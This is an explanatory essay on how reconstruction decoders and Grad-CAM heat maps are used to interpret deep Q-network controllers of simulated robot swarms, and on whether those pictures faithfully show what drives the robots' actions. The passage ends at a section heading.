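# Deconvolution and Grad-CAM pictures of deep Q-networks in robot swarms: what they show and whether they are faithful

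## How the robot swarm learns from camera images, and what needs explaining

Swarm robotics uses many simple robots in place of one capable machine. Each robot senses only its immediate surroundings, no central computer gives orders, and whatever the group achieves comes from interactions between its members. A group at Hiroshima University trained simulated swarms to steer from camera images. Their controller was a deep Q-network, a neural network that learns from rewards which action to take. The controller worked, but nobody could tell from its weights why. Xiaotong Nie's doctoral thesis, *Optimizing Controllers of Swarm Robotic Systems with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), therefore used images rebuilt from the network's internal activity, heat maps from a method called Grad-CAM, and tests that cover part of the camera image with a grey square. The main question about such pictures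 is whether they are faithful, meaning that they show what actually drives the robots' choices.

Swarms are attractive because they are redundant: *Recent trends in robot learning and evolution for swarm robotics* (2023), a review, explains that no job depends on one particular robot, so the group can lose or gain members without much change in what it achieves. Because control is decentralised, swarms are also hard to design. The designer has a goal for the group but can program only the individual robots, and has to guess how dozens of local reactions will add up. Most designers still do this by hand, through trial and error. In automatic design, the designer instead defines a score, and an algorithm searches for a controller that scores well. When the review appeared in April 2023, no swarm was yet used in a real application.

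Researchers have usually searched for swarm controllers with evolutionary algorithms, which select and mutate controllers over many generations. These algorithms are poorly suited to camera images because, as Yufei Wei explains in the doctoral thesis *Automatic Generation of Collective Behaviors for Robotic Swarms*, raw pixels greatly increase the number of weights in the controller, and searching so large a space takes a prohibitive amount of computing. In most earlier work, people avoided the problem by choosing which features of the sensor data the controller would receive. Wei, Nie and colleagues (2019) instead tried deep Q-learning in *Developing End-to-End Control Policies for Robotic Swarms Using Deep Q-learning*, and their simulated robots learned directly from pixels to travel between two landmarks. They did not explain the controller in that paper, and Nie's pictures for the same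 task came later.

Other studies have since extended learned swarm controllers. In *Sharing Experience for Behavior Generation of Real Swarm Robot Systems*, Yasuda and Ohkura had physical robots travel between two landmarks and pool their experience to learn faster. In *Generating collective foraging behavior for robotic swarm using deep reinforcement learning*, Jin, Liang and colleagues (2020) applied the camera-based approach to simulated robots that carry food to a nest. Jin's thesis, *Designing Controllers for Robotic Swarms with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added simulated drones and found one controller "relatively scalable up to 48 agents". Outside Hiroshima, Batra, Huang and colleagues (2022) trained a controller in simulation and ran it on real quadrotors in *Decentralized Control of Quadrotor Swarms with End-to-end Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

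### Deep Q-learning

Deep Q-learning works in discrete time steps. At each step a robot receives an observation *s*, carries out an action *a*, receives a reward *r* (a number calculated by the designer's rules) and arrives at a new observation *s′*. The rule that picks an action from an observation is the policy. A Q-value, written Q(*s*, *a*), estimates the total future reward that the robot will collect if it takes action *a* now and chooses well afterwards. Later rewards count for less, because a reward *n* steps ahead is multiplied by γ*ⁿ*, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Once the Q-values are good, the policy is to take the action with the highest Q-value.

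Nobody knows the right Q-values in advance. What makes them learnable is a consistency condition, the Bellman equation, which the optimal values Q* have to satisfy:

Q*(*s*, *a*) = expected value of [ *r* + γ · max over *a′* of Q*(*s′*, *a′*) ]

The value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action at the next step. Training reduces the network's deviations from this equation. Suppose the network puts the value of driving straight ahead at 9. The robot drives ahead and collects a reward of 1, and the highest Q-value for its new observation is 10. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, the right-hand side is 1 + 0.95 × 10 = 10.5, so the estimate of 9 was 1.5 too low. The square of that gap, 2.25, is the Bellman error for the step, and the algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it.

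The 10 in this sum is itself an estimate from the network, so the training targets change as the network's weights change. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) contrasts this with supervised learning, where the targets are fixed before training begins. The only outside information in Q-learning is the reward. The paper introduced the deep Q-network and showed that it could learn from raw pixels, beating earlier approaches on six of the seven Atari games tested. Like the swarm controller, this network has one output per action, so a single pass gives the Q-values of every available action.

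Two further devices keep the learning stable. The first is experience replay, in which the algorithm stores each transition (*s*, *a*, *r*, *s′*) in a memory and trains on random samples from it rather than on transitions in the order they occurred. Successive camera frames are very similar, and random sampling breaks up that correlation. Replay also lets the algorithm use each experience several times. It guards against a feedback loop that Mnih and colleagues describe, in which a network that currently rates turning left highest produces mostly left-hand experience and then trains on little else. Nie's memory held 3,000 transitions, from which the algorithm drew batches of 32. The whole memory held no more than a single robot produces in one full-length episode, and far less than the one million frames that Mnih and colleagues kept, so it averages over a much shorter stretch of past behaviour.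 *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) later replaced uniform sampling with sampling that favours the more informative transitions, and did better on 41 of 49 Atari games.

The other device is random exploration. With probability ε the robot ignores its Q-values and picks an action at random, because otherwise it might never discover that an untried action earns more reward. Nie set ε to 1 for the first episode, which made every action random, lowered it over the next eight episodes and then held it at 0.1. Training lasted 100 episodes of at most 3,000 time steps each, with the discount factor γ set to 0.95. At that value, a reward 14 steps ahead counts for about half its size, and one 100 steps ahead for less than one per cent. A robot that has just left one landmark would therefore get almost no guidance from the reward at the other, which is a good reason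 to give it rewards along the way.

### The round-trip task

Thirty-six robots move in a simulated field of 40 by 30 metres, enclosed by a wall 6 metres high. A yellow landmark stands at one end and a blue one at the other, each with a semicircular zone 10 metres in radius. Two orange obstacles in the outer part of the field block two-thirds of the way. The robots start in the centre, each with a randomly chosen landmark as its destination. When a robot enters its destination's zone, the other landmark becomes its destination. The aim is to make as many trips as possible.

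Each robot is a disc one metre across. It carries a camera with a 90-degree field of view, eight infrared sensors that measure distances up to one metre, a compass, and a coloured LED on top that shows the other robots where it is heading. The LED has the colour of the opposite landmark, so a robot heading for yellow glows blue and one heading for blue glows yellow. When a robot is heading for the yellow landmark, a yellow patch in its camera image may be its goal or an oncoming robot, and a blue patch may be the wrong landmark or a robot going the same way. The controller therefore needs shape, size or position as well as colour to decide how to steer.

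The robot moves by choosing one of six settings for the speeds of its left and right wheels. It can stop, drive straight ahead at full speed, or turn to either side by running one wheel at full or half speed while the other stands still, but it cannot reverse.

Four rules determine the reward at each time step:

- a reward for reaching the current destination;
- a reward if the camera image contains more pixels of the current landmark than it did one step earlier;
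- a reward if it contains more LED pixels of fellow robots with the same destination than one step earlier;
- a penalty for coming within half a metre of another object.

Nie later compared heat maps from three reward settings, which differ in the destination reward, the landmark reward and the collision penalty; the listed reward for fellow robots' LEDs is 5 in all three. The two pixel rewards fill the gap that the discount leaves, because a robot receives them during the journey, for turning towards the landmark, moving nearer to it or getting companions into view. But they reward an *increase* in pixels, and nothing is deducted when the landmark leaves the picture. A robot could in principle earn the landmark reward repeatedly by turning away from the landmark and back again. Nie's swarms did travel between the landmarks, so this loophole did not dominate their behaviour, but it makes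 a high reward weak evidence of any particular way of steering. Nie instead judges the swarm by the number of arrivals and collisions.

### From pixels to wheel speeds

The controller's input is the two most recent camera frames, each 128 by 128 pixels in three colours. Using two frames instead of one provides some information about movement. Mnih and colleagues gave their Atari network four greyscale frames. Greyscale would hardly work for the round-trip task, because the robots have to tell the landmarks apart by colour.

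The frames pass through three convolutional layers. Each layer has 32 filters, which are 4 by 4 blocks of weights that slide across the image two positions at a time (a stride of 2) and produce one number at each stop. The grid of numbers from one filter is called a feature map, and its high values mark the places where the image matches the filter's pattern. If the image is 128 pixels wide, a filter in the first layer has (128 − 4)/2 + 1 = 63 possible positions across it. The same formula gives 30 positions for the second layer, after rounding down, and 14 for the third.

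| Stage | What happens | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Input | two colour frames | 128 × 128 pixels, 3 colours, 2 frames |
| Convolution 1 | 32 filters, 4 × 4, stride 2 | 32 feature maps of 63 × 63 |
| Convolution 2 | 32 filters, 4 × 4, stride 2 | 32 feature maps of 30 × 30 |
| Convolution 3 | 32 filters, 4 × 4, stride 2 | 32 feature maps of 14 × 14 |
| Fully connected layer | combines the last feature maps with infrared distances and destination | 128 values |
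| Output layer | one unit per wheel setting | 6 Q-values |

Each cell in the last feature maps depends on a patch of 22 by 22 pixels, about a sixth of the image's width, and the patches of neighbouring cells are offset by 8 pixels. Any heat map built from these feature maps is therefore coarse, even if it looks smooth after being enlarged to the size of the camera image. A single cell also cannot detect that the landmark is on the left while another robot approaches on the right. Only the fully connected layer can combine the two, because each of its units receives input from every cell. That layer also contains most of the network's weights, roughly 800,000 compared with about 36,000 in the three convolutional layers together.

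More importantly, the infrared distances and the robot's current destination enter the network only at the fully connected layer, after the convolutions. If a trained network receives the same two frames twice, once with yellow as the destination and once with blue, the feature maps will be identical. The Q-values can differ completely, and for a competent controller they must, because the robot should drive towards the landmark in view in one case and turn away from it in the other. A picture made from the feature maps alone cannot show this difference. The infrared readings also cover the whole range in which the collision penalty applies, so a robot may swerve because of a reading that corresponds to no pixel. A map drawn over the camera image cannot show this cause.

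The networks that Nie set out to explain have an extra branch of layers that rebuilds the input image from the last feature maps, and they are trained on a reconstruction loss as well as the Bellman error.

### Why success does not explain itself

Counting arrivals shows that a controller works, but not how. A robot that reaches the yellow landmark may have steered by it, or may just as well have followed another robot's blue light and used the landmark only in the last few metres. Both count as arrivals, but a robot that follows others gets lost if those ahead of it break down, while one that steers by the landmark gets lost if something hides it. Because a swarm is supposed to survive the loss of members, a designer would want to know which behaviour the training has produced.

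Nie remarks that inspecting a network's weights yields no intuitive conclusions, because there is no simple connection between the weights and the function the network approximates. The pictures were meant to help people find and correct faults in a controller, and to give them grounds for trusting it. In *Generating Collective Behavior of Robotic Swarm based on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tetsuyama, Morimoto and colleagues (2019) analysed the convolutional layers of another swarm controller because they found it difficult to understand how its performance improved.

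Nie also notes that a robot's mistakes are harder to identify than an image classifier's. If a classifier calls a dog a cat, an investigator can check the photograph's label, find the mistake, and know which case to look into. Nobody can label a robot's left turn as correct or incorrect in that way, because its merit depends on what happens over the following steps, which depends partly on 35 other robots.

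### Plausible and faithful explanations

A post hoc explanation comes from a model that has already been trained and wasn't designed to be understandable. An intrinsically interpretable model, such as a small decision tree, has rules that a person can follow directly. Grad-CAM and the grey-square test are post hoc because both analyse a trained network without changing it. The rebuilt images fit this definition less well, because the layers that produce them are trained together with the controller and affect what it learns.

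*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties of post hoc explanations. An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. The paper is about language processing, but its central distinction applies unchanged to images. An explanation can have either property without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg consider plausible but unfaithful explanations the most dangerous, because people act on them.

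Their example is an invented heat map that marks the supposedly important words of a text. It highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking maps, and so make better decisions. But every map misrepresents the model, which never relied on what was highlighted. A heat map over a robot's camera image could mislead in the same way. If it always highlighted the landmark, it would look right to anyone who knows the task, even if the controller was following an LED.

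Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to grade the explanation would not have needed it. This standard is awkward for a field that presents its results as pictures, since people naturally judge a picture by whether it makes sense to them. Jacovi and Goldberg also note, without endorsing it, that heat maps assume the parts of an input contribute to the output independently of each other. This assumption is doubtful in the round-trip task. A landmark straight ahead makes driving forward attractive, but much less so if another robot is in the way, so the importance of one patch depends on what another contains.

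They do not expect explanations to be perfectly faithful, though, because every explanation simplifies and a determined critic can always find an input where it departs from the model. They regard a string of such refutations as unproductive, and prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model, task and set of inputs. For example, a heat map might be fairly faithful when a lone robot faces a landmark but unreliable when the robot is in a crowd.

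On this view, the lack of a standard for correct actions is less of an obstacle than Nie suggests. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using correct answers in tests of faithfulness even where they exist, because an explanation has to cover a model's errors as well as its successes, and using correct answers biases the test towards what the model should have done. When a robot drives into an orange obstacle, some combination of pixels, distances and destination gave that action the highest Q-value. One can test whether a picture has identified that combination by changing the inputs or the weights and measuring the result, without first deciding where the robot should have gone.

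## The case for reconstruction: showing what the network keeps of the image

A convolutional network turns an image into thousands of numbers that nobody can read directly. One way to inspect them is to turn them back into an image and see what remains of the original. Nie added layers to the swarm controller for this purpose and called them a deconvolutional network, or Deconvnet. Two different methods go by that name. The original method traces a single activation back to the pixels through the network's own filters and involves no training. The other trains a second network to rebuild the whole image. Nie used the second method, so the evidence for the original deconvnet does not apply to the swarm pictures.

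### The original deconvnet

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know which pattern in an image makes a given part of an image classifier respond. Their deconvnet starts from one activation, a single number in one feature map, and works backwards:

1. Run the image through the classifier, choose an activation, and set every other activation in that layer to zero.
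2. Undo the pooling. Max pooling shrinks a feature map by keeping only the largest value in each small region, which loses that value's position. The method records the position on the way up, in a variable called a switch, and on the way down it puts the value back there.
3. Rectify, which means replacing negative values with zero. The classifier's own feature maps contain no negative values, so a valid reconstruction of them should not either.
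4. Apply the transposed filters. On the way up, a 4 by 4 filter multiplies 16 inputs by 16 weights and adds the products into one number. On the way down, the method multiplies one number by the same 16 weights and spreads the products over the 16 positions.

The method repeats steps 2 to 4 for each layer until it reaches the pixels. The result looks like a small piece of the original image, with the structures that contributed most to the activation standing out.

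These projections showed that one feature map was responding to grass in the background, even though the nine image patches with the strongest responses seemed to have little in common. Projections from an earlier classifier exposed faults in its first two layers. Zeiler and Fergus corrected them with smaller filters and a smaller stride, and classification improved. They also covered parts of the image with a grey square. Activity in the feature map dropped sharply when the square hid the structure that appeared in the projection, which is good evidence that the structure had excited the map. However, later theoretical work proved that deconvnet projections partly recover the input image regardless of the classifier's output.

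The deconvnet has no learned parts of its own, so its pictures can change during training only if the classifier changes or a different image becomes the one that activates the feature map most strongly. Zeiler and Fergus used it to follow a classifier through training and saw the lower layers settle within a few passes through the data, while the upper layers took 40 to 50 passes.

### Trained decoders

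Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, warn against confusing their method with the deconvnet. They keep a classifier's weights fixed, compute its features for a large set of photographs, and train a second network, the decoder, to reconstruct each photograph from its features. The decoder enlarges a small grid in steps, inserting zeros between the values and using learned filters to fill the gaps. The two methods get confused because researchers often call such layers deconvolutional too. But the decoder learns its own filters, whereas the deconvnet reuses transposed copies of the classifier's, as the survey *How convolutional neural network see the world* (2018) explains.

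Training minimises the average squared difference between the photograph *x* and the decoder's output *f*(φ), where φ stands for the features. The function that does this best is

*f*(φ) = E[ *x* | φ ]

which is the average of all images that could have produced the features φ, with likelier images counting for more. Suppose that the swarm controller's features record where another robot's LED is but not its colour, and that half of the LEDs in such positions are yellow and half blue. Yellow is full red and green with no blue, and blue is the reverse, so the decoder's best answer is a mid-grey spot. A grey or blurred patch therefore marks something that the features leave open. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016) blames this averaging for the over-smoothed look of such reconstructions.

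Dosovitskiy and Brox applied the method to the well-known image classifier AlexNet and recovered colours and the rough positions of objects from its last layer, and even from the predicted class probabilities. This was surprising because a classifier has no obvious need to preserve either. The result is also the best argument for using trained decoders. AlexNet had finished training before the decoder existed, so the decoder could not have put the information there.

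However, a decoder can add things that the features lack. Dosovitskiy and Brox also rebuilt colour photographs from hand-designed features computed from greyscale versions. The features contained no colour, but the decoder often coloured sky, sea, grass and trees correctly because it had learned what photographs usually look like. This would be even easier in the swarm's arena, which never changes. The obstacles are always orange, so a decoder could colour one correctly from its outline alone. The landmarks are a better test of whether the features keep colour, since they share a shape and differ in colour.

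### The swarm experiment

The argument for reconstructing the swarm's camera images starts from compression. Two colour frames of 128 by 128 pixels contain 128 × 128 × 3 × 2 = 98,304 numbers, while the last feature maps contain 14 × 14 × 32 = 6,272, about a sixteenth as many. The convolutional layers cannot preserve every possible image intact, so they have to discard something. How much they must discard from the images robots actually encounter is less clear, since two successive frames of the same arena are highly redundant. If landmarks and LEDs survive the compression and become clearer as training goes on, it is natural to think that the controller has learned to extract the information it needs. Nie concludes that the changing reconstructions let an observer follow how the convolutional layers learn, and so understand the control strategy better at each stage.

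Nie trained the decoder and the controller together, on a single loss:

*L* = λ · (Bellman error) + (1 − λ) · (reconstruction error)

The reconstruction error is the squared difference between the camera input and the rebuilt image. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and lowering it shifts the emphasis from reward to reconstruction. Nie ran five trials for each of three settings and counted how often the robots reached their destinations.

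| λ | Weight on reconstruction | Highest mean arrivals | Reconstructed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 74 | textures that are hard to interpret, at both episode 9 and episode 88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 81 | simple coloured regions at episode 14; edges of landmarks and LEDs at episode 66 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 69 | visually better than at λ = 1.0 |

Nie judged λ = 0.5 the best balance and kept it for the later experiments. The arrivals support the modest claim that a controller can learn the round-trip task while also learning to rebuild its input. Reconstruction may help because it gives the convolutional layers something to learn from in the first episodes, when the robots move at random and rarely reach a landmark.

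The ranking of the three settings is much less secure. When Nie later tested one finished controller for thirty episodes, its arrivals had a standard deviation of 12.56, so a gap of seven between averages of five trials may well be noise. Lowering λ also weakens the reward signal as well as strengthening reconstruction, so the tenfold cut in the weight on the Bellman error could by itself explain the slower learning at λ = 0.1.

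Setting λ = 0.5 does not mean that the two losses had equal influence. Nie calls the reconstruction error a mean squared error, but the printed formula is half the *sum* of the squared differences. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and each of the 98,304 is wrong by 0.1. The sum version gives 0.5 × 98,304 × 0.01, or about 492, and the mean version gives 0.01. A Bellman error of 2.25 would then make up very little of the total loss with the sum version, but nearly all of it with the mean version.

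### What the improving pictures can support

The reconstructions show recognisable landmarks at λ = 0.5 and meaningless textures at λ = 1.0, a setting Nie describes as having no interpretability. At λ = 1.0 the weight on the reconstruction error is 1 − 1 = 0, so on the loss as printed, the decoder is never trained and its weights stay at their random starting values for all 100 episodes. The textures at episode 88 would therefore look much the same even if the features contained a perfect record of the landmark. The contrast between the two settings looks like the strongest evidence in the experiment, but it doesn't show that the features at λ = 1.0 lack the landmark.

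Untrained decoders do not always produce textures. *Randomness in Deconvolutional Networks for Visual Representation* (2017) reports satisfactory reconstructions from a random encoder and a random decoder, both untrained. The comparison is still unsound, because a picture from an untrained decoder depends heavily on the decoder's architecture and initial random weights. A bad picture is therefore not evidence that training on reward alone leaves the landmark out of the features.

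At λ = 0.5 the decoder learns, but the reconstruction error also propagates back through it and trains the convolutional layers to produce features that are easy to decode. An autoencoder, a network trained only to reproduce its input through a narrow middle layer, would also show landmarks more and more clearly over training, even though it has no policy. The edges at episode 66 may be in the features because the controller needs them to steer, or equally because Nie trained the network to reconstruct the image.

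Dosovitskiy and Brox measured how much difference this makes by comparing their fixed AlexNet with versions whose weights were trained along with the decoder's. Joint training made reconstructions from the higher layers far better, and images rebuilt from the last convolutional layer were almost perfect. They interpreted the gap between the two results as an estimate of the information that AlexNet loses because its training objective is unrelated to reconstruction. An observer of the swarm wants to see that loss, and joint training removes much of it. *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014) also distinguishes autoencoders, which use reconstruction as a form of supervision, from methods for visualising a network that learned something else.

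Freezing the features solves only part of the problem, because the pictures can still improve as the decoder learns. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) fixed the encoder and trained only the decoder, and the reconstruction of a single held-out image still grew steadily more accurate. Someone who saw only the pictures could easily conclude that the encoder was improving. The swarm pictures are further complicated because a better policy takes the robots to different places, which changes the images the decoder trains on. By episode 66 the decoder has probably trained on more images of landmarks than it had by episode 14.

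*Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a looser version of the inference. It compares five agents by training a separate image-rebuilding network on the observations each one collected. The reconstructions for the deep Q-network were blurry, which the paper takes as a sign of underdeveloped or noisy internal encodings. But the rebuilding network was trained on the agent's observations, not on its internal features, so the blur could just as well mean that the agent had visited places that are hard to reconstruct.

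Nie's picture from episode 66 may still be accurate. The later experiments used the controller with λ = 0.5, and its features do appear to keep the edges of landmarks and LEDs. But the picture cannot show why the features keep those edges, or whether the robot uses them to steer.

### Information kept and information used

The second doubt, about use, would remain even if the decoder had played no part in training. The Q-values come from the fully connected layers, which are free to ignore any feature. Suppose one feature, *f*₁, measures how far to the left the landmark is and another, *f*₂, measures the height of the horizon, and that the trained network computes

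Q(turn left) = 3*f*₁ + 0 · *f*₂

A decoder that receives both features can draw the horizon accurately, but raising the horizon would change the picture without changing the Q-value.

Zeiler and Fergus found an example of this in a photograph of a car. The strongest feature in the top convolutional layer responded to the text on the bodywork, but covering the wheel lowered the probability of the correct class the most. The text was strongly represented in the features but influenced the classification less than the wheel did.

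*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) isolates the effect in toy networks that compress 16 inputs into 4 hidden values and then reconstruct the inputs. The experiment froze the hidden values and trained the output stage to suppress one input, labelled B. Over 30 networks, a standard score for telling when B was present (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) fell on average from 0.795 to 0.540. Restoring B's output weights and bias brought the score back to 0.795. The hidden values had kept all their information about B, but the suppressed output had used almost none of it.

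What the feature maps lack is more informative than what they contain. If they contain nothing about fellow robots' LEDs, the policy cannot be following those LEDs, because the camera image has no other route to the Q-values. That result would be useful to a designer who worries that the robots merely follow each other. But an LED missing from a reconstruction does not prove that the feature maps contain nothing about it. An LED that covers 5 by 5 pixels takes up about 0.15 per cent of a frame, so leaving it out barely increases the squared error that a decoder is trained to minimise over the whole image. A more sensitive test would train a small network to predict something specific from the features, such as whether an LED is in view and what colour it is. Even then, *Hidden not Deleted* cautions that a sufficiently sensitive decoder may still be able to recover a very faint trace.

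### A control that would help

Recent robotics research has settled on training decoders after the model is frozen, which is cleaner than training them jointly. *Motion-guided Contrastive Regularization For Latent World Models* (2026), for example, freezes a trained world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change, and then trains decoders without altering it. All clips from one episode go into either the training set or the validation set, since a decoder could otherwise score well by memorising near-identical frames. Two of the tasks use 9,000 episodes for training and 1,000 for validation.

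In *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026), encoders learned partly by working out which action had led from one observation to the next in a simple world containing a triangular agent. A decoder then reconstructed images from the frozen features. When the agent could move and turn, the reconstructions had the right position and orientation. When it could move but not turn, they showed a blurred, roughly symmetrical blob in the right place. When it had no control at all, they showed an average of all the positions. The decoder had no influence on the features, so these differences must come from what each encoder had learned to keep.

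The same approach would suit the swarm controller. An experimenter would train one network on reward alone, leave a second with its random starting weights, freeze both, and train an identical decoder for each on the same camera images. Each decoder would then rebuild images from episodes left out of the decoders' training.

The random network matters because random filters preserve much of the image. *Randomness in Deconvolutional Networks for Visual Representation* found that decoders learned faster and rebuilt images better from a random convolutional network than from a pretrained one. *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (2016) likewise measured lower reconstruction error for a random version of VGG, a deeper image classifier, than for the trained version. A sharp reconstruction is therefore not evidence that a network has learned anything.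 If anything, training on a task tends to make the reconstruction worse, because the network discards information the task does not need.

The reconstructions would be evidence that the reward-only network had learned to look for landmarks if its decoder redrew them about as well as the random network's decoder, or better, but redrew the sky and the wall worse. Overall error would hide this selective loss, so the experimenter should measure the error separately for each kind of object. The simulator makes that easy, since it already counts landmark pixels and LED pixels to calculate the rewards. If both decoders redrew everything equally well, the reconstructions would not show anything about what training had achieved.

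*What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) applied this kind of control to large robot policies that take camera images and verbal instructions. It tested how well a simple readout from frozen features could predict progress towards success, measured by R², the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for. The best policy features reached 0.76, but a random projection reached 0.56, so most of what the readout could find was available without any learned features. The study treats whether the same readout helps a robot choose better actions as a separate question.

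### Reconstruction in an Atari agent

Five years before Nie's thesis, Annasamy and Sycara (2018) trained an Atari player with a reconstruction loss in *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*. Their decoder also shaped the features, so the objection to joint training applies to their work too. But they tied the decoder more closely to the network's decisions than Nie did, and then tested their interpretations of the pictures.

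Their network, the i-DQN (interpretable DQN), compresses the screen into an embedding of 256 numbers. For each action it also stores 20 learned vectors of the same length, called keys, each with a fixed return between −25 and 25. To compute an action's Q-value, the network compares the embedding with that action's keys and averages their returns, giving more weight to closer matches. If a key with a return of 25 gets a weight of 0.8 and a key with a return of −5 gets 0.2, the Q-value is 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × (−5) = 19. Running a key through the decoder produces a picture of the sort of screen for which the network predicts that return from that action. The swarm's decoder, by contrast, works from feature maps that the network computes before it receives the robot's destination, and its pictures are not specific to any action.

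In Ms. Pac-Man, the pictures for the highest return contained yellow blobs in many places, which Annasamy and Sycara took to be remembered positions of Pac-Man. To check whether the pictures captured the policy, they chose actions by comparing the current screen with the decoded keys, and counted how often these matched the agent's choices. The best version matched about 31 per cent of the time, against 11 per cent for random guessing among nine actions. Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because three actions made up nearly 65 per cent of the agent's moves, so always guessing the most common one would match over 20 per cent of the time. Annasamy and Sycara suggest that the decoder may be partly at fault, since it never received a key as input during training.

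In the i-DQN, raising the weight on reconstruction from 0.05 to 0.5 or 5, with the other weights fixed, gave visibly better images but cut the Ms. Pac-Man score by about 45 per cent. The swarm, by contrast, had its best result with substantial weight on reconstruction. One possible reason is that the i-DQN has to fit everything for both reconstruction and control into 256 numbers, while the swarm's decoder and controller share 6,272.

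The most informative results came from changing the game. The pictures had suggested that the agent memorised positions, so Annasamy and Sycara added an extra pellet right beside a path the agent had followed in training. The agent went past without eating it and continued its practised moves. In Space Invaders, the pictures had suggested that the agent habitually shot from the far left, which worked against the triangular formation of ships in training. With the triangle turned upside down, the agent shot from the left again and failed to clear the ships. Annasamy and Sycara concluded that the features were shallow and did not represent how objects relate to one another.

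These tests support claims about the policy much better than the pictures do, because they measure what the agent does. But they don't show why the extra pellet left the agent's behavior unchanged. Annasamy and Sycara thought the pellet was probably missing from the embedding, since the agent's confidence in its usual action stayed high, but the agent would have behaved the same way if it had encoded the pellet and given it no weight.

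## The case for Grad-CAM: showing which region supports an action

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) works back from a single output of the network, such as the Q-value for turning left, and marks the parts of the camera image whose features raise it. A decoder's reconstruction of the image looks the same whichever action the robot is about to take, and it can include a horizon that the network encodes but never uses. A Grad-CAM map should leave that horizon unmarked. Grad-CAM is therefore better suited than reconstruction to a designer who wants to know whether the robots steer by the landmarks or by each other.

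### From class activation mapping to Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM extends an older method, class activation mapping (CAM), which works only on networks of one particular design. As He, Aouf and Song explain in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV Autonomous Navigation* (2020), the network has to reduce each of its last feature maps to a single average, a step known as global average pooling, and feed these averages directly into the output layer. Write *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*) for the value of feature map *k* in row *i* and column *j*, and *Z* for the number of cells in a map. If *w*ₖ is the weight between the average of map *k* and an output *y*, then, leaving aside a constant,

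*y* = Σₖ *w*ₖ · (1/*Z*) Σᵢⱼ *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

Adding over the maps first and the positions afterwards gives the same total:

*y* = (1/*Z*) Σᵢⱼ CAM(*i*, *j*), where CAM(*i*, *j*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ · *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

CAM(*i*, *j*) is the heat map. Its average over all cells equals the output, so the map divides the whole output among the places in the image. This makes it faithful by construction as an account of the last step, though it doesn't explain how the convolutional layers compute their features.

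The swarm controller has a different design, and for good reason. The average of a feature map is much the same whether a landmark's edge lies on the left or on the right, yet the robot has to turn in opposite directions. Its fully connected layer therefore has separate weights for all 196 cells of each map, which leaves no single *w*ₖ for CAM to use. Grad-CAM calculates a substitute from gradients. The gradient of a Q-value with respect to a cell is the rate at which the Q-value would change if that cell's value rose slightly. For the swarm controller, the procedure runs as follows:

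1. Run the camera frames, infrared distances and destination through the network, and choose an action *a*, normally the one with the highest Q-value.
2. Calculate the gradient of Q(*s*, *a*) with respect to every cell of the last feature maps, which makes 6,272 gradients.
3. Average the gradients within each map to get its weight: αₖ = (1/*Z*) Σᵢⱼ ∂Q(*s*, *a*)/∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)
4. Multiply each map by its weight, add the results, and replace negative totals with zero: GradCAM(*i*, *j*) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ · *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*))
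5. Enlarge this grid to the size of the image and lay it over the image in colour, from blue for low values to red for high ones.

In a network with CAM's design, the gradient is *w*ₖ/*Z* at every cell of map *k*, so the average gradient is also *w*ₖ/*Z*. Grad-CAM therefore produces the CAM map divided by the constant *Z*, with negative cells set to zero. This link to CAM is the best theoretical argument for Grad-CAM, but it doesn't fully apply to the swarm controller, where gradients can differ between cells of the same map.

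A network with two 2-by-2 feature maps is small enough to work through by hand. In the table, a slash separates each map's upper and lower rows.

| | Feature map 1 | Feature map 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 0, 0 / 0, 3 | 2, 0 / 0, 0 |
| Gradients | 4, 0 / 0, 0 | 2, 2 / 2, 2 |
| Weight (average gradient) | 1 | 2 |
| Weight × values | 0, 0 / 0, 3 | 4, 0 / 0, 0 |

Adding the two entries in the bottom row gives the heat map 4, 0 / 0, 3. Suppose map 1 responds to the edges of landmarks, map 2 responds to LEDs, and the action is driving straight ahead. A viewer would conclude that the LED at the upper left supports driving ahead and that the landmark at the lower right supports it slightly less. The first conclusion is sound, but the gradient at the landmark's cell is zero, so the 3 there comes entirely from averaging.

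If the 4 among the gradients were −4, the weight of map 1 would be −1 and the sum would be 4, 0 / 0, −3. The last step would then replace the −3 with zero. By the method's arithmetic, the landmark would count against driving ahead, but it would look irrelevant on the map. A robot approaching an obstacle has good reason not to drive ahead, and a map for driving ahead would leave that reason out. An investigator would have to look for it in the maps for the other actions.

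Nie chose Grad-CAM because it needs no retraining, works with any convolutional network and takes little computation. One forward pass and one backward pass produce the whole map, while covering 196 positions one at a time would take 196 more forward passes per frame.

Grad-CAM also has an advantage for this controller because the same two frames can produce different heat maps for the two destinations, whereas a decoder produces the same picture for either one. Grad-CAM's gradients pass back through the fully connected layer, where the destination enters. The maps can differ if that layer contains rectified units, which output zero for any negative input, because the destination then influences which units are active, and only active units pass gradients back. An experimenter could use this as a check by keeping the frames, swapping the destination and comparing the maps for one action.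 Identical maps would be a bad sign, since the destination should change the Q-values. Nie reports no such comparison.

### How much detail a 14 by 14 grid can show

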